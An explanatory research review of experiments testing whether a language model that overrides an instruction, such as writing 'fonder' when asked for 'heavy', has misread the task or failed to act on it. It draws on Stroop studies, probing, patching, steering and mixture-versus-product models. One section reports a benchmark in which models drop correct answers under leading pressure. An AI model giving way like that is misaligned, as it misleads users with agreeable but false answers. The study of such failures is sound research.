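# Experiments that test whether a language model overriding an instruction has misread the task or failed to act on it

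## Instruction overrides and two explanations of them

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers train it first on a huge amount of writing and then to do what users ask. The two kinds of training usually agree, but sometimes they conflict, and the model does the habitual thing instead of what the user asked for. For example, if a user asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow", the model may write "fonder".

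The example comes from Memo Trap, a test built from altered sayings and described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The instructed answer, which is the output the instruction calls for, is "heavy", and the habitual answer is "fonder". The error counts as an instruction override if the model was able to follow the instruction but did something else that its training or context favoured. If the model was too weak to understand the request, the error is only a failure to do the task.

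One explanation, the misidentified-task account, is that the model got the task wrong. It inferred from the prompt that it should complete a well-known proverb, and did so. Nothing inside the model favoured "heavy", so there was no conflict between that answer and the proverb's usual ending. Similarly, a shopper who mishears a friend's "fifty eggs" as "fifteen" buys fifteen, unaware of the mistake.

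According to the suppressed-desire account, the model worked out that the user wanted "heavy" and was disposed to write it, but a stronger tendency to complete the proverb in the familiar way determined the output. Similarly, a driver might agree to stop at the post office but turn for home at the usual junction, even though he could have said at any point what he had agreed to do. Brain damage can make such slips common. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients with prefrontal injuries who often end up at a familiar destination when they fail to reach a new one. "Desire" here means an internal state that pushes behaviour towards an outcome, and implies no feeling or consciousness.

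McKenzie and colleagues already sort such failures in a similar way. They put Memo Trap under "strong prior", their heading for cases where a model prefers memorised sequences to instructions, and keep a separate heading, "distractor task", for cases where a model can confuse an easier task with the real one. These are hypotheses about causes, and the accuracy scores behind them cannot show which cause was at work. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that "fonder" might not be an error, because the model could be starting a longer ending, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy".

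### The Stroop task and the lost goal

Psychologists call the response that training has made strongest for a given input the prepotent response. The standard demonstration is the Stroop task (1935), in which participants see a colour word printed in another colour, such as GREEN in red, and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink colour match. Miller and Cohen (2001) attribute this to "a strong prepotent tendency to read the word", which competes with the weaker response the task requires. Answering "fonder" instead of "heavy" is roughly like reading the word instead of naming the ink colour.

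A participant who says "green" may have been trying to name the ink, but the competing tendency to read the word was stronger. Or the participant may have briefly lost the goal of naming the ink, so nothing competed with reading the word. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called the second kind of lapse goal neglect, in which a person disregards a requirement despite having understood and remembered it. They had seen it in patients with frontal-lobe damage and showed that some healthy people do it too, especially when a task is new, gives little feedback on errors or makes several demands at once.

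Kane and Engle (2003) found a way to test whether people make errors because they lose the goal of naming the ink color or because they fail to hold back the word. Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022) explain the reasoning in *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits*. Kane and Engle varied how often the word matched its ink, and compared people with high and low working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind despite distraction. In a list where most words conflict with their ink, each conflict reminds participants of the goal. In a list where most words match, reading the word usually gives the right answer, so participants have to remember the goal on their own for the rare conflict. If people with low capacity were simply worse at holding back the word, they should do worse on both lists. The groups differed mainly on the list where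 most words matched, which suggests that people with low capacity were losing the goal.

Kane and Engle also distinguished between errors and delays. In their two-process model, a participant who has lost the goal gives the wrong answer, which mainly raises error rates. One who still has the goal but must resolve a conflict tends to answer correctly but slowly, which mainly raises reaction times.

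Critics of this inference suggested that matching words might trigger reading more strongly in people with low working memory capacity. The lists would then differ in how strongly reading competes with color naming, which could explain the result without reference to goals. Later experiments weakened this objection by holding constant how often each particular word matched its ink, and the difference between the groups remained. Hood and colleagues ran a more direct test in which participants stopped every 24 trials and said aloud either "name the color not the word" or an irrelevant sentence about their psychology class. The goal reminder removed the link between working memory and Stroop errors when separate groups received the two statements, but it gave no consistent benefit when the same people received both. Even the positive result has two possible explanations, because a reminder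 can restore a lost goal or strengthen one that was still present. The same problem arises whenever a researcher repeats or rewords an instruction to a language model.

Goal neglect does not exactly match either account of the "fonder" answer. People who neglect a goal have understood the instructions, whereas the misidentified-task account holds that the model has not. Yet the goal of naming the ink colour has no influence on them when they answer, and in that respect they resemble the shopper more than the driver. A model might also fail in this in-between way, by registering the request and then not using it. It cannot forget the request quite as a person does, because the instruction normally stays in the text it processes at every step.

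### Stroop tests on models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including the Stroop task, to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In the Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the ink. The models' average accuracy was 92.6% when the word and label agreed and 55.5% when they conflicted. The published figures for people are 97.6% and 92.5%. The models answered with the word instead of the label on 37.6% of the conflicting trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

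Giving the word accounts for about five in six of the models' errors on conflicting trials, which random confusion does not explain. But both accounts predict this, because a model would give the word if it took the task to be reading or if reading overrode its attempt to name the label. The average of .376 could also come from some models reading the word nearly every time or from most models doing so occasionally.

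The easy trials, in which word and label agreed, also can't settle whether the models knew what to do. Of the 54 models, 51 scored above chance on them, but Hou and colleagues observe that a model can pass these trials by reading the word. They also cite work by Hu and Lewis (2025) on a memory task, in which apparent capacity limits could be misunderstandings of the task. The large effect appeared mostly in smaller models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess over human interference was only .043, with an interval that includes zero. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. The text version has no time limit and yields no reaction times, so it lacks a counterpart to half of Kane and Engle's evidence.

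Models that take images as well as text can be given something closer to the original task. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, showed coloured words to Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for the ink colour in nine different wordings. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%, so the model can evidently detect the ink colour. Teker and colleagues attribute the high scores to clear and specific prompts, which would fit the misidentified-task account. But the worst wording began "Ink color only", which also seems clear, while the best asked for "the color of the letters in this picture". In a separate comparison, accuracy was 31.1% with an instruction to ignore the written word and 60.0% with a shorter one that never mentioned the word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn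 the model towards it. If so, wording can affect how strongly the written word competes with the ink colour as well as how clear the task is, and a change in accuracy does not show which of the two was responsible.

### Weakness of will

Philosophers call acting against one's own view of what to do akrasia, or weakness of will. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) takes the idea from Aristotle, for whom the akratic person chooses one course while judging another to be better, and from Donald Davidson, who specified that the judgement is about what is best "all things considered". The suppressed-desire account describes a similar failure but assumes less. It requires that the model identified the instructed task and was disposed to do it, but leaves open whether a model judges anything to be best.

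Yang's Akrasia Benchmark measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure. It has 132 questions on stable facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions, each asked in four ways. The baseline prompt asks the question plainly, the second rephrases it, and the third repeats it after about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler. The fourth adds a temptation, such as a claim that many people give another answer, a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question like "It's not Paris, is it?" Only questions the model answers correctly at baseline count, and a later wrong answer to one of them is an akratic slip.

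The three models that Yang reports in detail kept 98% to 100% of their answers under rephrasing and filler. Under temptation, Llama 3.1 8B kept 83% to 88%, depending on how the program sampled its words, GPT-4o-mini kept 94% to 96%, and Qwen2.5 7B kept 96% or 97%. These models are small and now old, and the questions were easy for them. Still, all three kept fewer answers under temptation, and neither rephrasing nor filler accounts for the drop.

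The lapse may not be weakness of will, because it occurs under a different prompt from the baseline one that provides the evidence for the model's judgement. A model that reads "Many people say it's London" may treat the remark as evidence and change its answer, or infer that the user wants agreement. In either case, it is not acting against a judgement in favour of Paris that it still holds. Yang offers both kinds of explanation, guessing that the cause is ingrained training effects in small models and over-interpretation of the question in large ones. He calls the measure "way too simplistic", and claims only that it detects some akratic symptoms. A harder test of the same design would have the same limit, because the answer alone cannot reveal a suppressed desire, which by definition did not determine the output.

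### Tools for looking inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and processes the result. Researchers call the numbers a model computes on a particular text its activations, as distinct from its weights, which are set during training.

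Each layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector rather than replacing it. This running vector, one for each text position, is called the residual stream. A trace of the request for "heavy" could persist there through many layers while later ones add support for "fonder".

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The logit of "heavy" minus the logit of "fonder" therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This margin measures how strongly the model favors one token over the other, which right-or-wrong scoring doesn't record, and it can partly substitute for the missing reaction times.

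Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses it that way. One of his prompts defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the habitual one is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". In the small model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability margin in favour of "forest" averaged 16.64 over six such controls and fell to 8.03 with "doctor". At 8.03, "forest" is still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so a test that checked only which word was more probable would have recorded no interference. Averaged over many items, the margin shrank in all 11 models and model variants that Wang tried. The familiar meaning therefore affects the output, but the margin could shrink because the model reads the definition less strongly or because the habitual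 answer competes more strongly.

Researchers can test what information a model holds at some point in its computation by training a probe, a simple classifier, on its activations. They might record the residual stream at one layer for prompts that ask for the usual ending of a saying and for prompts that ask for a changed one, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. Success on new prompts shows that the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. A poorly designed probe may also detect only the difference in wording between the two sets of prompts.

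The logit lens needs no such training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there, to get next-word probabilities. If "heavy" had the highest probability at a middle layer and "fonder" had the highest at the final layer, the instructed answer would appear to have been displaced in between. But middle layers may encode information in a form that the output matrix decodes poorly, so a low probability for "heavy" is weak evidence that the model never represented it.

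Both methods only read from the model, while activation patching intervenes in it. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies activations from one run into the other and sees whether the output changes. Wang copied activations from control prompts into conflicting prompts that redefined a word as its opposite, for example "small" as "big". He measured recovery as the margin regained divided by the margin lost, so 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. In five models of one to two billion parameters, patching the defined word, its new meaning and the later mention of the word together gave recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. When he took the activation for the new meaning from a different item, recovery fell in every case. The habitual answer's logit still dropped, but the instructed answer's dropped much further than it had with the matching patch. So for these redefinitions,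 recovery depended on supporting the instructed answer as well as suppressing the habitual one.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Teker and colleagues steered CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, by subtracting a vector for one colour from an image's representation and adding a vector for another. They counted a success when the edited image lay closer to a caption for the new colour than to one for the old. Vectors for the written word succeeded every time and vectors for the ink 36.7% of the time, so the habitual cue was also much easier to shift. Task vectors, activation patterns that make a model perform a particular task when inserted, apply the same kind of intervention to whole tasks. Such experiments show how a model behaves when a researcher changes its activations, but other evidence is needed to show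 that a similar influence was present in the model when it wrote "fonder".

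## What each explanation predicts

Both accounts predict that the model writes "fonder", but only the suppressed-desire account predicts that it also has a tendency to write "heavy". Researchers can look for this difference in four ways: decode the task from the model's activations, patch in the instructed task, clarify the prompt, or check whether the instructed answer is still present inside the model when it writes the habitual one.

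| Test | Misidentified-task account predicts | Suppressed-desire account predicts | Result against misidentified task | Result against suppressed desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding: which task do the activations encode during an override? | The habitual task, with the instructed one absent or faint | The instructed task, about as clearly as when the model obeys | The instructed task is as clear in overrides as in obedient runs | A probe that detects the instructed task in obedient runs finds only the habitual one |
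| Patching: does inserting the instructed task repair the override? | Yes, at the strength the task normally has | No, repair requires weakening the habitual response | Insertion works on prompts with no strong habit but fails here | Insertion at normal strength works with the habit left intact |
| Disambiguating context: does clarification help when it adds no emphasis? | Yes | Very little | Overrides persist although the context settles the task | Overrides stop |
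| Retained answer: does the instructed answer outscore a matched control word, and win once its competitor is gone? | No, another habitual answer takes over | Yes | The instructed answer beats the control and then wins | The instructed answer scores no higher than the control |

These are the predictions of the two accounts in their pure forms, and each test needs controls before its result means much.

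### Decoding the task

In the decoding test, a researcher trains a probe on the model's activations to distinguish requests for a saying's usual ending from requests for a changed one, using only requests that the model obeys. The researcher then applies the probe to the activations from an override. If the probe classifies the override as a request for the usual ending, the model has probably misread the task. If it classifies the override as a request for a changed ending, as confidently as when the model obeys, a misreading is unlikely.

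A probe may detect only the wording of an instruction. One way to check is to test it on a prompt that contains the same instruction, but not addressed to the model, such as a story in which a teacher tells a pupil to end the saying with "heavy", followed by a request for the usual proverb. If the probe gives the same result on this prompt, it is detecting the wording.

A probe can also detect two tasks at once. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small open models examples from which to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation links two numbers to a result. They then corrupted one example so that it fitted a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the corruption made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer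 fitted the corrupted rule 81% of the time, though only one example supported that rule.

Probes found both rules in the early and middle layers. With the logit lens, neither rule had much probability until the late layers, where the corrupted one reached about 0.30, compared with zero when all the examples agreed. The models had therefore registered both rules. But a model that is unsure which rule the examples illustrate would produce the same readings as one that has settled on the right rule and then fails to apply it. Detecting the instructed task is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. It is more useful to compare how strongly the task is represented in overrides and in obedient runs on similar material.

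### Inserting the instructed task

In the patching test, a researcher copies the activations that carry the instructed task from a run where the model followed the instruction into one where it overrode the instruction. These activations might be a task vector, or a function vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. If the model had the wrong task, the patch corrects it, and the later layers should then produce "heavy". If the model already had the right task, the patch replaces those activations with similar ones and should change little.

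Steering adds a vector whose length the researcher chooses. A large enough vector towards the instructed task can overcome a habit that is still intact, so a repair achieved that way fits both accounts. A repair favours the misidentified-task account only if it works at the strength the instructed task has in obedient runs. A repair may also fail because the vector is a poor one, so the vector should at least produce the instructed behaviour on prompts where no habit opposes it.

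Repairs that weaken a component are also ambiguous, because their interpretation depends on where in the network they take effect. Jiao and colleagues improved performance by over 10% by masking a small number of heads. Some were in early and middle layers and attended disproportionately to examples in certain positions. Others were in late layers and reduced support for the correct rule when a corrupted example was present. Masking a late head seems to weaken competition with the correct rule, whereas masking an early one may change the evidence from which the model infers the rule. The two kinds of heads were also connected, since masking the early heads reduced the late heads' contribution to the wrong rule.

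### Clarifying without insisting

Disambiguating context is added text that clarifies which task is meant without adding emphasis or pressure. For the proverb, it might be "This exercise collects new endings for old sayings." The sentence does not repeat "heavy", mention "fonder" or demand anything. It should correct the misreading if the model had interpreted the request as one for the ordinary proverb. If the model had already interpreted the request correctly, the sentence adds no information, and the model should still write "fonder".

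Emphasis can change behaviour without adding information. *Task Matters* (2025) gave Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B an instruction to rely on a supplied text, in three wordings. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on" and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Forcefulness changed the two models' scores by different amounts, but the ranking of the easier and harder conditions stayed the same. The wordings differ in meaning as well as emphasis, because "try to" permits a fallback that "only" rules out. Still, testing a similar set of wordings alongside a clarification would give some idea of how much insistence alone can improve scores.

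Two further controls would help. The first replaces the clarification with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place. The second adds the clarification to prompts that the model already handles correctly and measures the margin between the instructed answer and the next most likely answer. If the margin grows there too, the clarification is probably strengthening the instructed response as well as identifying it. A clarification that fails doesn't rule out a misreading, since a model that overlooked the instruction may overlook the clarification too.

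### Looking for the retained answer

If the model was disposed to write "heavy", its activations should still show some sign of this when it writes "fonder". But a raised score for "heavy" in a middle layer might only reflect the word's presence in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) finds that models give higher logits to tokens that have appeared in the prompt, even random ones, and calls this effect contextual entrainment.

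A matched control word separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of appearing in the prompt. A researcher could place "purple" in the prompt as often and as recently as "heavy", without asking the model to write it. Only the instruction should then make "heavy" more probable than "purple". A control word missing from the prompt wouldn't show this, because "heavy" could be more probable simply because it appeared there.

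The measurement also has to be taken during the override. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), for example, uses false statements that a model corrects when they appear alone but not when they appear within a routine task. Correcting a statement on its own shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that the knowledge was active during the task.

The other half of the test removes the habitual answer to see what replaces it. A researcher can block the model from outputting the word "fonder", or disable the internal process that favours the proverb. These two methods can give opposite results.

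### Mixture and competition

Let x be the prompt, y a possible next word and t a task. If the model is uncertain which task the prompt calls for, a mixture gives the probability of each word:

p(y|x) = Σₜ p(t|x) · p(y|t,x)

Here p(t|x) is the model's probability that the task is t, and p(y|t,x) is the probability of the word given that task. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a mixture as a process that chooses one component model and then generates the data from it. This fits the misidentified-task account, in which the model identifies a task, correctly or not, and that task alone determines the word. In the pure case, p(t|x) is close to 1 for the habitual task.

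A competition adds weighted log-probabilities:

log p(y|x) = Σₜ wₜ · log p(y|t,x) − log Z

The weight wₜ is the strength of task t's influence, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this is a weighted form of what Hinton calls a product of experts, where each "expert" is a component model. He describes the unweighted version as drawing one answer independently from each expert, and repeating this until all the answers match.

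Suppose the only possible endings are "heavy", "fonder" and "stronger". The instructed task on its own would give them probabilities of .90, .02 and .08, and the proverb habit would give .01, .90 and .09. An equal mixture averages the two, so "heavy" gets (.90 + .01)/2 = .455. An equal-weight product multiplies each ending's two probabilities and takes the square root, which gives about .095, .134 and .085, and then divides each result by their sum, .314.

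| | heavy | fonder | stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed task alone | .90 | .02 | .08 |
| Habit alone | .01 | .90 | .09 |
| Mixture, equal weights | .455 | .46 | .085 |
| Product, equal weights | .30 | .43 | .27 |
| Mixture, weights .2 and .8 | .19 | .72 | .09 |
| Product, weights .2 and .8 | .05 | .79 | .16 |

Both rules make "fonder" the most probable word, but they give "stronger" different probabilities. "Stronger" is unlikely under both tasks but nearly impossible under neither, whereas "heavy" is nearly impossible under the habit and "fonder" is nearly impossible under the instruction. Multiplication therefore penalises "heavy" and "fonder" and leaves "stronger", the compromise word, with .27. A mixture can't give a word more probability than the higher of the two tasks' probabilities for it, so no mixture could give "stronger" more than .09.

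*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a more extreme example. A monster is under one of three beds. One observer has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the third bed a probability of 49.98%. Averaging their probabilities leaves that figure unchanged, while an equal-weight product raises it to 94.6%.

An experiment that records only "heavy" and "fonder" would not show this difference, because with two possible answers and suitable weights, either rule can produce any probability between the components' own values. The experiment also needs to include at least one compromise word and estimate how probable that word is under each task alone.

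If only the habit is at work, as the misidentified-task account holds, deleting "fonder" from the same example leaves "stronger" with a probability of .90 and "heavy" with .10. In the equal-weight product, "heavy" wins narrowly with .53. But if the instructed task has a weight of .2 and the habit .8, "heavy" gets only .22 and "stronger" wins. The instructed task still influences that result, but the habit also raises the probability of familiar endings other than "fonder". Disabling the habit would return "heavy" to .90, if the instructed task then had full weight. So if the instructed answer doesn't win after one word is deleted, that is weak evidence against the suppressed-desire account.

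A win for "heavy" is also limited evidence. After "fonder" is deleted, the equal mixture gives "heavy" .84, more than the product does, so a model that was merely unsure what the user wanted would pass the test easily. The result counts against a complete misreading but does not show that the model had identified the task.

Steering is similarly ambiguous, because either of two changes can make "heavy" the most likely answer. In the equal-weight product, raising the instructed task's weight from .5 to 1 increases the probability of "heavy" from .30 to .68, with the habit's weight unchanged. Halving the habit's weight instead increases it to .51.

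Both formulas are idealisations. A transformer has no built-in step that performs either calculation, the separate task distributions are estimates, and some third task could have raised the compromise word's probability. The formulas also don't match the two explanations one to one. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) studies unintended tasks that a model infers from the prompt alongside the intended one, and models the combination as a product. Evidence for a product is therefore evidence that two influences combined, and one of them could still be a mistaken inference about what the user wanted.

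Douglas and colleagues use their model to correct the output. They run the full prompt to get logits L_O, run it again without the instruction to get L_W, and choose words using L_O + α(L_O − L_W), where α sets the size of the correction. The method improved results in 41 of 44 model-task pairs, with a median gain of 40 percentage points in tasks completed. This suggests that the instruction had usually affected the output in a way the correction could amplify. It does not show that the original output was a product, because the correction can also amplify the instruction's effect in a mixture. In the worked example, with the habit standing in for the prompt without its instruction and α set to 1, the correction turns the equal-weight product back into exactly .90, .02 and .08. Applied to the equal mixture, it gives "heavy" about .98.

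### Belief dynamics

The patching and clarification tests assume that informing a model about its task differs from strengthening its disposition to carry the task out. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of influence on a single scale. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a degree of belief in each possibility and revises those beliefs as evidence arrives.

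They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question came up to 128 earlier exchanges, all answered in keeping with some persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They also steered the model towards or away from that persona. They call the persona concept c and everything else c′, and describe the balance between them as

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

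The starting log-odds are b, the number of examples is N, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. The steering strength is m, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Examples act as evidence and steering shifts the prior belief, but both add to the total log-odds.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes the more probable concept after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. If steering adds 2, this happens after 16 examples. At 25 examples, the unsteered model would give the persona's answer 27% of the time and the steered model 73%. A modest amount of steering can therefore change behaviour a lot when the competing concepts are about equally probable.

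The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas, and its predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. However, the equation covers only two concepts at a time, fits average behaviour, and breaks down when steering is very strong. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

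If c is the instructed task, the equation fits both explanations of an override. A negative b could represent a belief that the user probably wants the proverb, or the strength of a habit. Adding a clarifying sentence, adding an emphatic one, and steering would all raise the total. If they all act on one quantity, a successful repair cannot show whether the model had misread the task or had understood it but followed a stronger habit.

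The good fit is not evidence against the suppressed-desire account either. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability that a model's answer matches a concept equals the model's belief in that concept. This assumption rules out a model identifying a task but failing to act on it, so their equation cannot represent a suppressed desire.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for something like this belief inside models. They trained small transformers on sequences with a hidden source, such as rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The activations were close to a weighted average of task vectors, one for each source, and the weights followed the probabilities that exact Bayesian reasoning would assign. When they replaced the weights in this average with random ones, the models' predictions moved towards the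 corresponding blend. For the dice, the KL divergence between the predictions and the blend, a standard measure of the gap, fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on the persona in the prompt rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of persona statements increased from 0 to 128. This part of the evidence is observational, and Yan and colleagues leave causal tests in pretrained models to future work. If overrides work the same way, a decoder might find the instructed task with a weight of 0.2 because the model still assigns a 20% probability to that task being what the user meant. The misidentified-task account would therefore predict a faint trace of the instructed task when the model is not quite certain which task the user meant.

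### Several tasks at once

Models can also carry out more than one task in a single step. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, 20 of each in random order, and measured the probability the model gave to each task's correct answer to a new question. In one prompt, the examples were sums with answers written in numerals or in one of three languages. For 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the correct answer a probability of 52% in numerals, 13% in English, 11% in French and 22% in Spanish. They call this task superposition and also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B.

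Superposition does not depend on mixed training data. A small model trained only on prompts with one task each still split its probability about evenly between two tasks when half the examples in a prompt came from each. In Llama-3 8B, patching in a weighted average of two task vectors also produced both answers. Compared with mixing examples in the prompt, this gave more irrelevant output and a less regular relation between the weights and the probabilities. Xiong and colleagues use the mixture formula to interpret superposition, but they describe the formula as an over-simplification.

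The models in these experiments represented several tasks at once, even though there was no single right task to identify and no task overrode another. So finding both "end with heavy" and "complete the proverb" in a model's activations would not by itself show that one had overridden the other. Superposition also makes misidentification a matter of degree, since a model may give the wrong task most of the weight while still representing the right one.

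The decoding test should use the position from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. Xiong and colleagues observe that models tend to settle on one task after that token, and call this generation collapse. Once a model has written "fonder", or the first part of it, the text itself favours the proverb. A probe applied after that point might find only the habitual task even if both were active a moment earlier.

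### Other explanations of the same error

The simplest alternative to a misread or suppressed task is copying from the prompt, which may explain some overrides. Copying makes the instructed answer more likely in the "heavy" example, but it makes the error more likely when the prompt contains the habitual answer, as it must when it bans that word. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences also become more probable after they appear in a prompt, even when they are false. The effect occurred across 26 models and was weaker in larger ones. Between 2% and 4% of attention heads controlled it, and turning them off reduced it without harming performance. If an override disappears when a researcher turns those heads off, copying is a good candidate for the cause.

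Priming is broader, because mentioning a word can make its meaning and related words more available as well as the word itself. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that forbidden concepts rebound immediately after an instruction not to mention them, and rebound more when longer or meaningful distractor text follows. But *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that although forbidden concepts were much easier to recover from activations than absent ones, they were harder to recover than concepts the prompt mentioned without a ban. This suggests that the effect comes mainly from mentioning the concept, and that the ban somewhat reduces it. A control for priming would therefore mention the same word without forbidding it.

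Another possibility is that the model never encoded the instruction. A first check is to delete the instruction and see whether the output changes. Douglas and colleagues say that a text induces a "strong prior" when the output probabilities stay nearly the same with or without the task description. If the instruction makes no difference to the output, the model may not have encoded it, or may have encoded it without acting on it, so this check has to be combined with decoding.

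A model may also encode the right task too weakly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) hypothesizes that models fail when the components for the right task are not active enough to overcome ordinary word association. For example, a model asked who made the Bluesmobile may answer "The Blues Brothers", the film in which the car appears, instead of "Dodge". As with a suppressed desire, the right task is represented but does not determine the answer. But here the task signal is weaker than in successful runs, whereas in a clear case of suppression it would have its usual strength and the competing signal would be unusually strong. A comparison with successful runs could distinguish the two, but only if the researcher measures both signals.

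Finally, the model may know what to do but be unable to do it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents given correct plans written by people completed only 38.5% of them. The agents often repeated actions, and when stuck, some searched the web or went straight to a web address. This fallback can look like a habit overriding an instruction, even though the agent has run out of workable steps.

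A model that does the familiar version of a task well may still be unable to do an unusual version. A model that can label a review as positive, for example, may be unable to reliably report the opposite label. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) pairs standard instructions with ones that ask for a well-defined departure from the usual goal, and counts how often models still give the standard answer. A better control than the familiar task is to apply the same unusual instruction to material with no strong habitual answer, as Wang did with words that have few associations. If the model fails there too, it lacks the ability, and its errors elsewhere are not instruction overrides.

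## Familiar quotations and altered puzzles

Memo Trap, the source of the "heavy" example, has 936 items. Each gives an instruction, the opening of a familiar phrase and two possible endings. McKenzie and colleagues rescaled the probabilities a model gave to the two endings so that they added up to 1. A model scored a point whenever it gave "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", even if both probabilities were originally very low, and guessing would score 50%. They suggest putting a full stop after each option, as their printed example does, to rule out longer endings that start with "fonder". People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answer key every time.

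In most families of models, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. Two families, OPT and PaLM, recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both started above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training on human ratings, which should make models better at following instructions, did not reliably help. In a related test, where models must copy a sentence exactly, including its mistake, two series of models with such training showed a stronger decline with size.

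This trend fits both accounts. A larger model has memorized more proverbs, and memorized them better. That makes it more likely to misread the prompt as a request to complete the proverb, and also more likely to produce "fonder" even when it has read the prompt correctly.

### Distractor tasks

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same items to four sizes of PaLM, a Google model. The largest had 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, accuracy on Memo Trap fell from 54.6% to 31.0%, then rose to 40.2%.

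To explain such curves, Wei and colleagues propose that each test contains a distractor task, which is easier than the true task and can be done in its place. In Memo Trap, the true task is to give a famous quotation the ending that the instruction asks for, and the distractor is to repeat the quotation word for word. They suggest that small models can do neither task and so guess, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. It also doesn't settle whether a model that repeats the quotation has misread the task or failed to act on it, because a large model could "ignore" the distractor either by no longer mistaking it for the request or by giving the instructed ending enough support to outweigh the familiar one.

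Failure on another test from the same contest looks more like misreading the task. The test asks a model to express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits and offers 94000 and 93786.33. Some larger models consistently choose the second, which is correct to two decimal places. Since 93786.33 isn't the ending of a famous text, these models most likely confused significant digits with decimal places. The cause is harder to identify in the "fonder" example because the wrong answer there is a memorised response.

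Wei and colleagues also put one worked example, an item with its answer, before each question. In one version they drew the example at random for each question, and in another they used the same example throughout.

| PaLM size (parameters) | No example | Random example | Fixed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6% | 55.9% | 55.1% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% | 38.3% | 53.1% |
| 62 billion | 31.0% | 44.1% | 69.7% |
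| 540 billion | 40.2% | 57.8% | 65.9% |

The example helped every model except the smallest, which barely changed. Adding written reasoning to the fixed example raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score to 90.4%. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the model had to write out an answer that matched the key exactly. The smallest model scored 4.5% under those rules.

### Prior-aware decoding

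Douglas and colleagues tried to define a distractor task mathematically. Their test for a strong prior measures the total variation distance between the model's output distributions with and without the task description. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the prior counts as strong if the distance is below a small threshold.

Their product formula multiplies two distributions, one driven by the nearby text and one for the continuation the whole prompt calls for. The distractor task enters only as the first of these and has no separate definition, so the formalism identifies a distractor only by its effect on the output.

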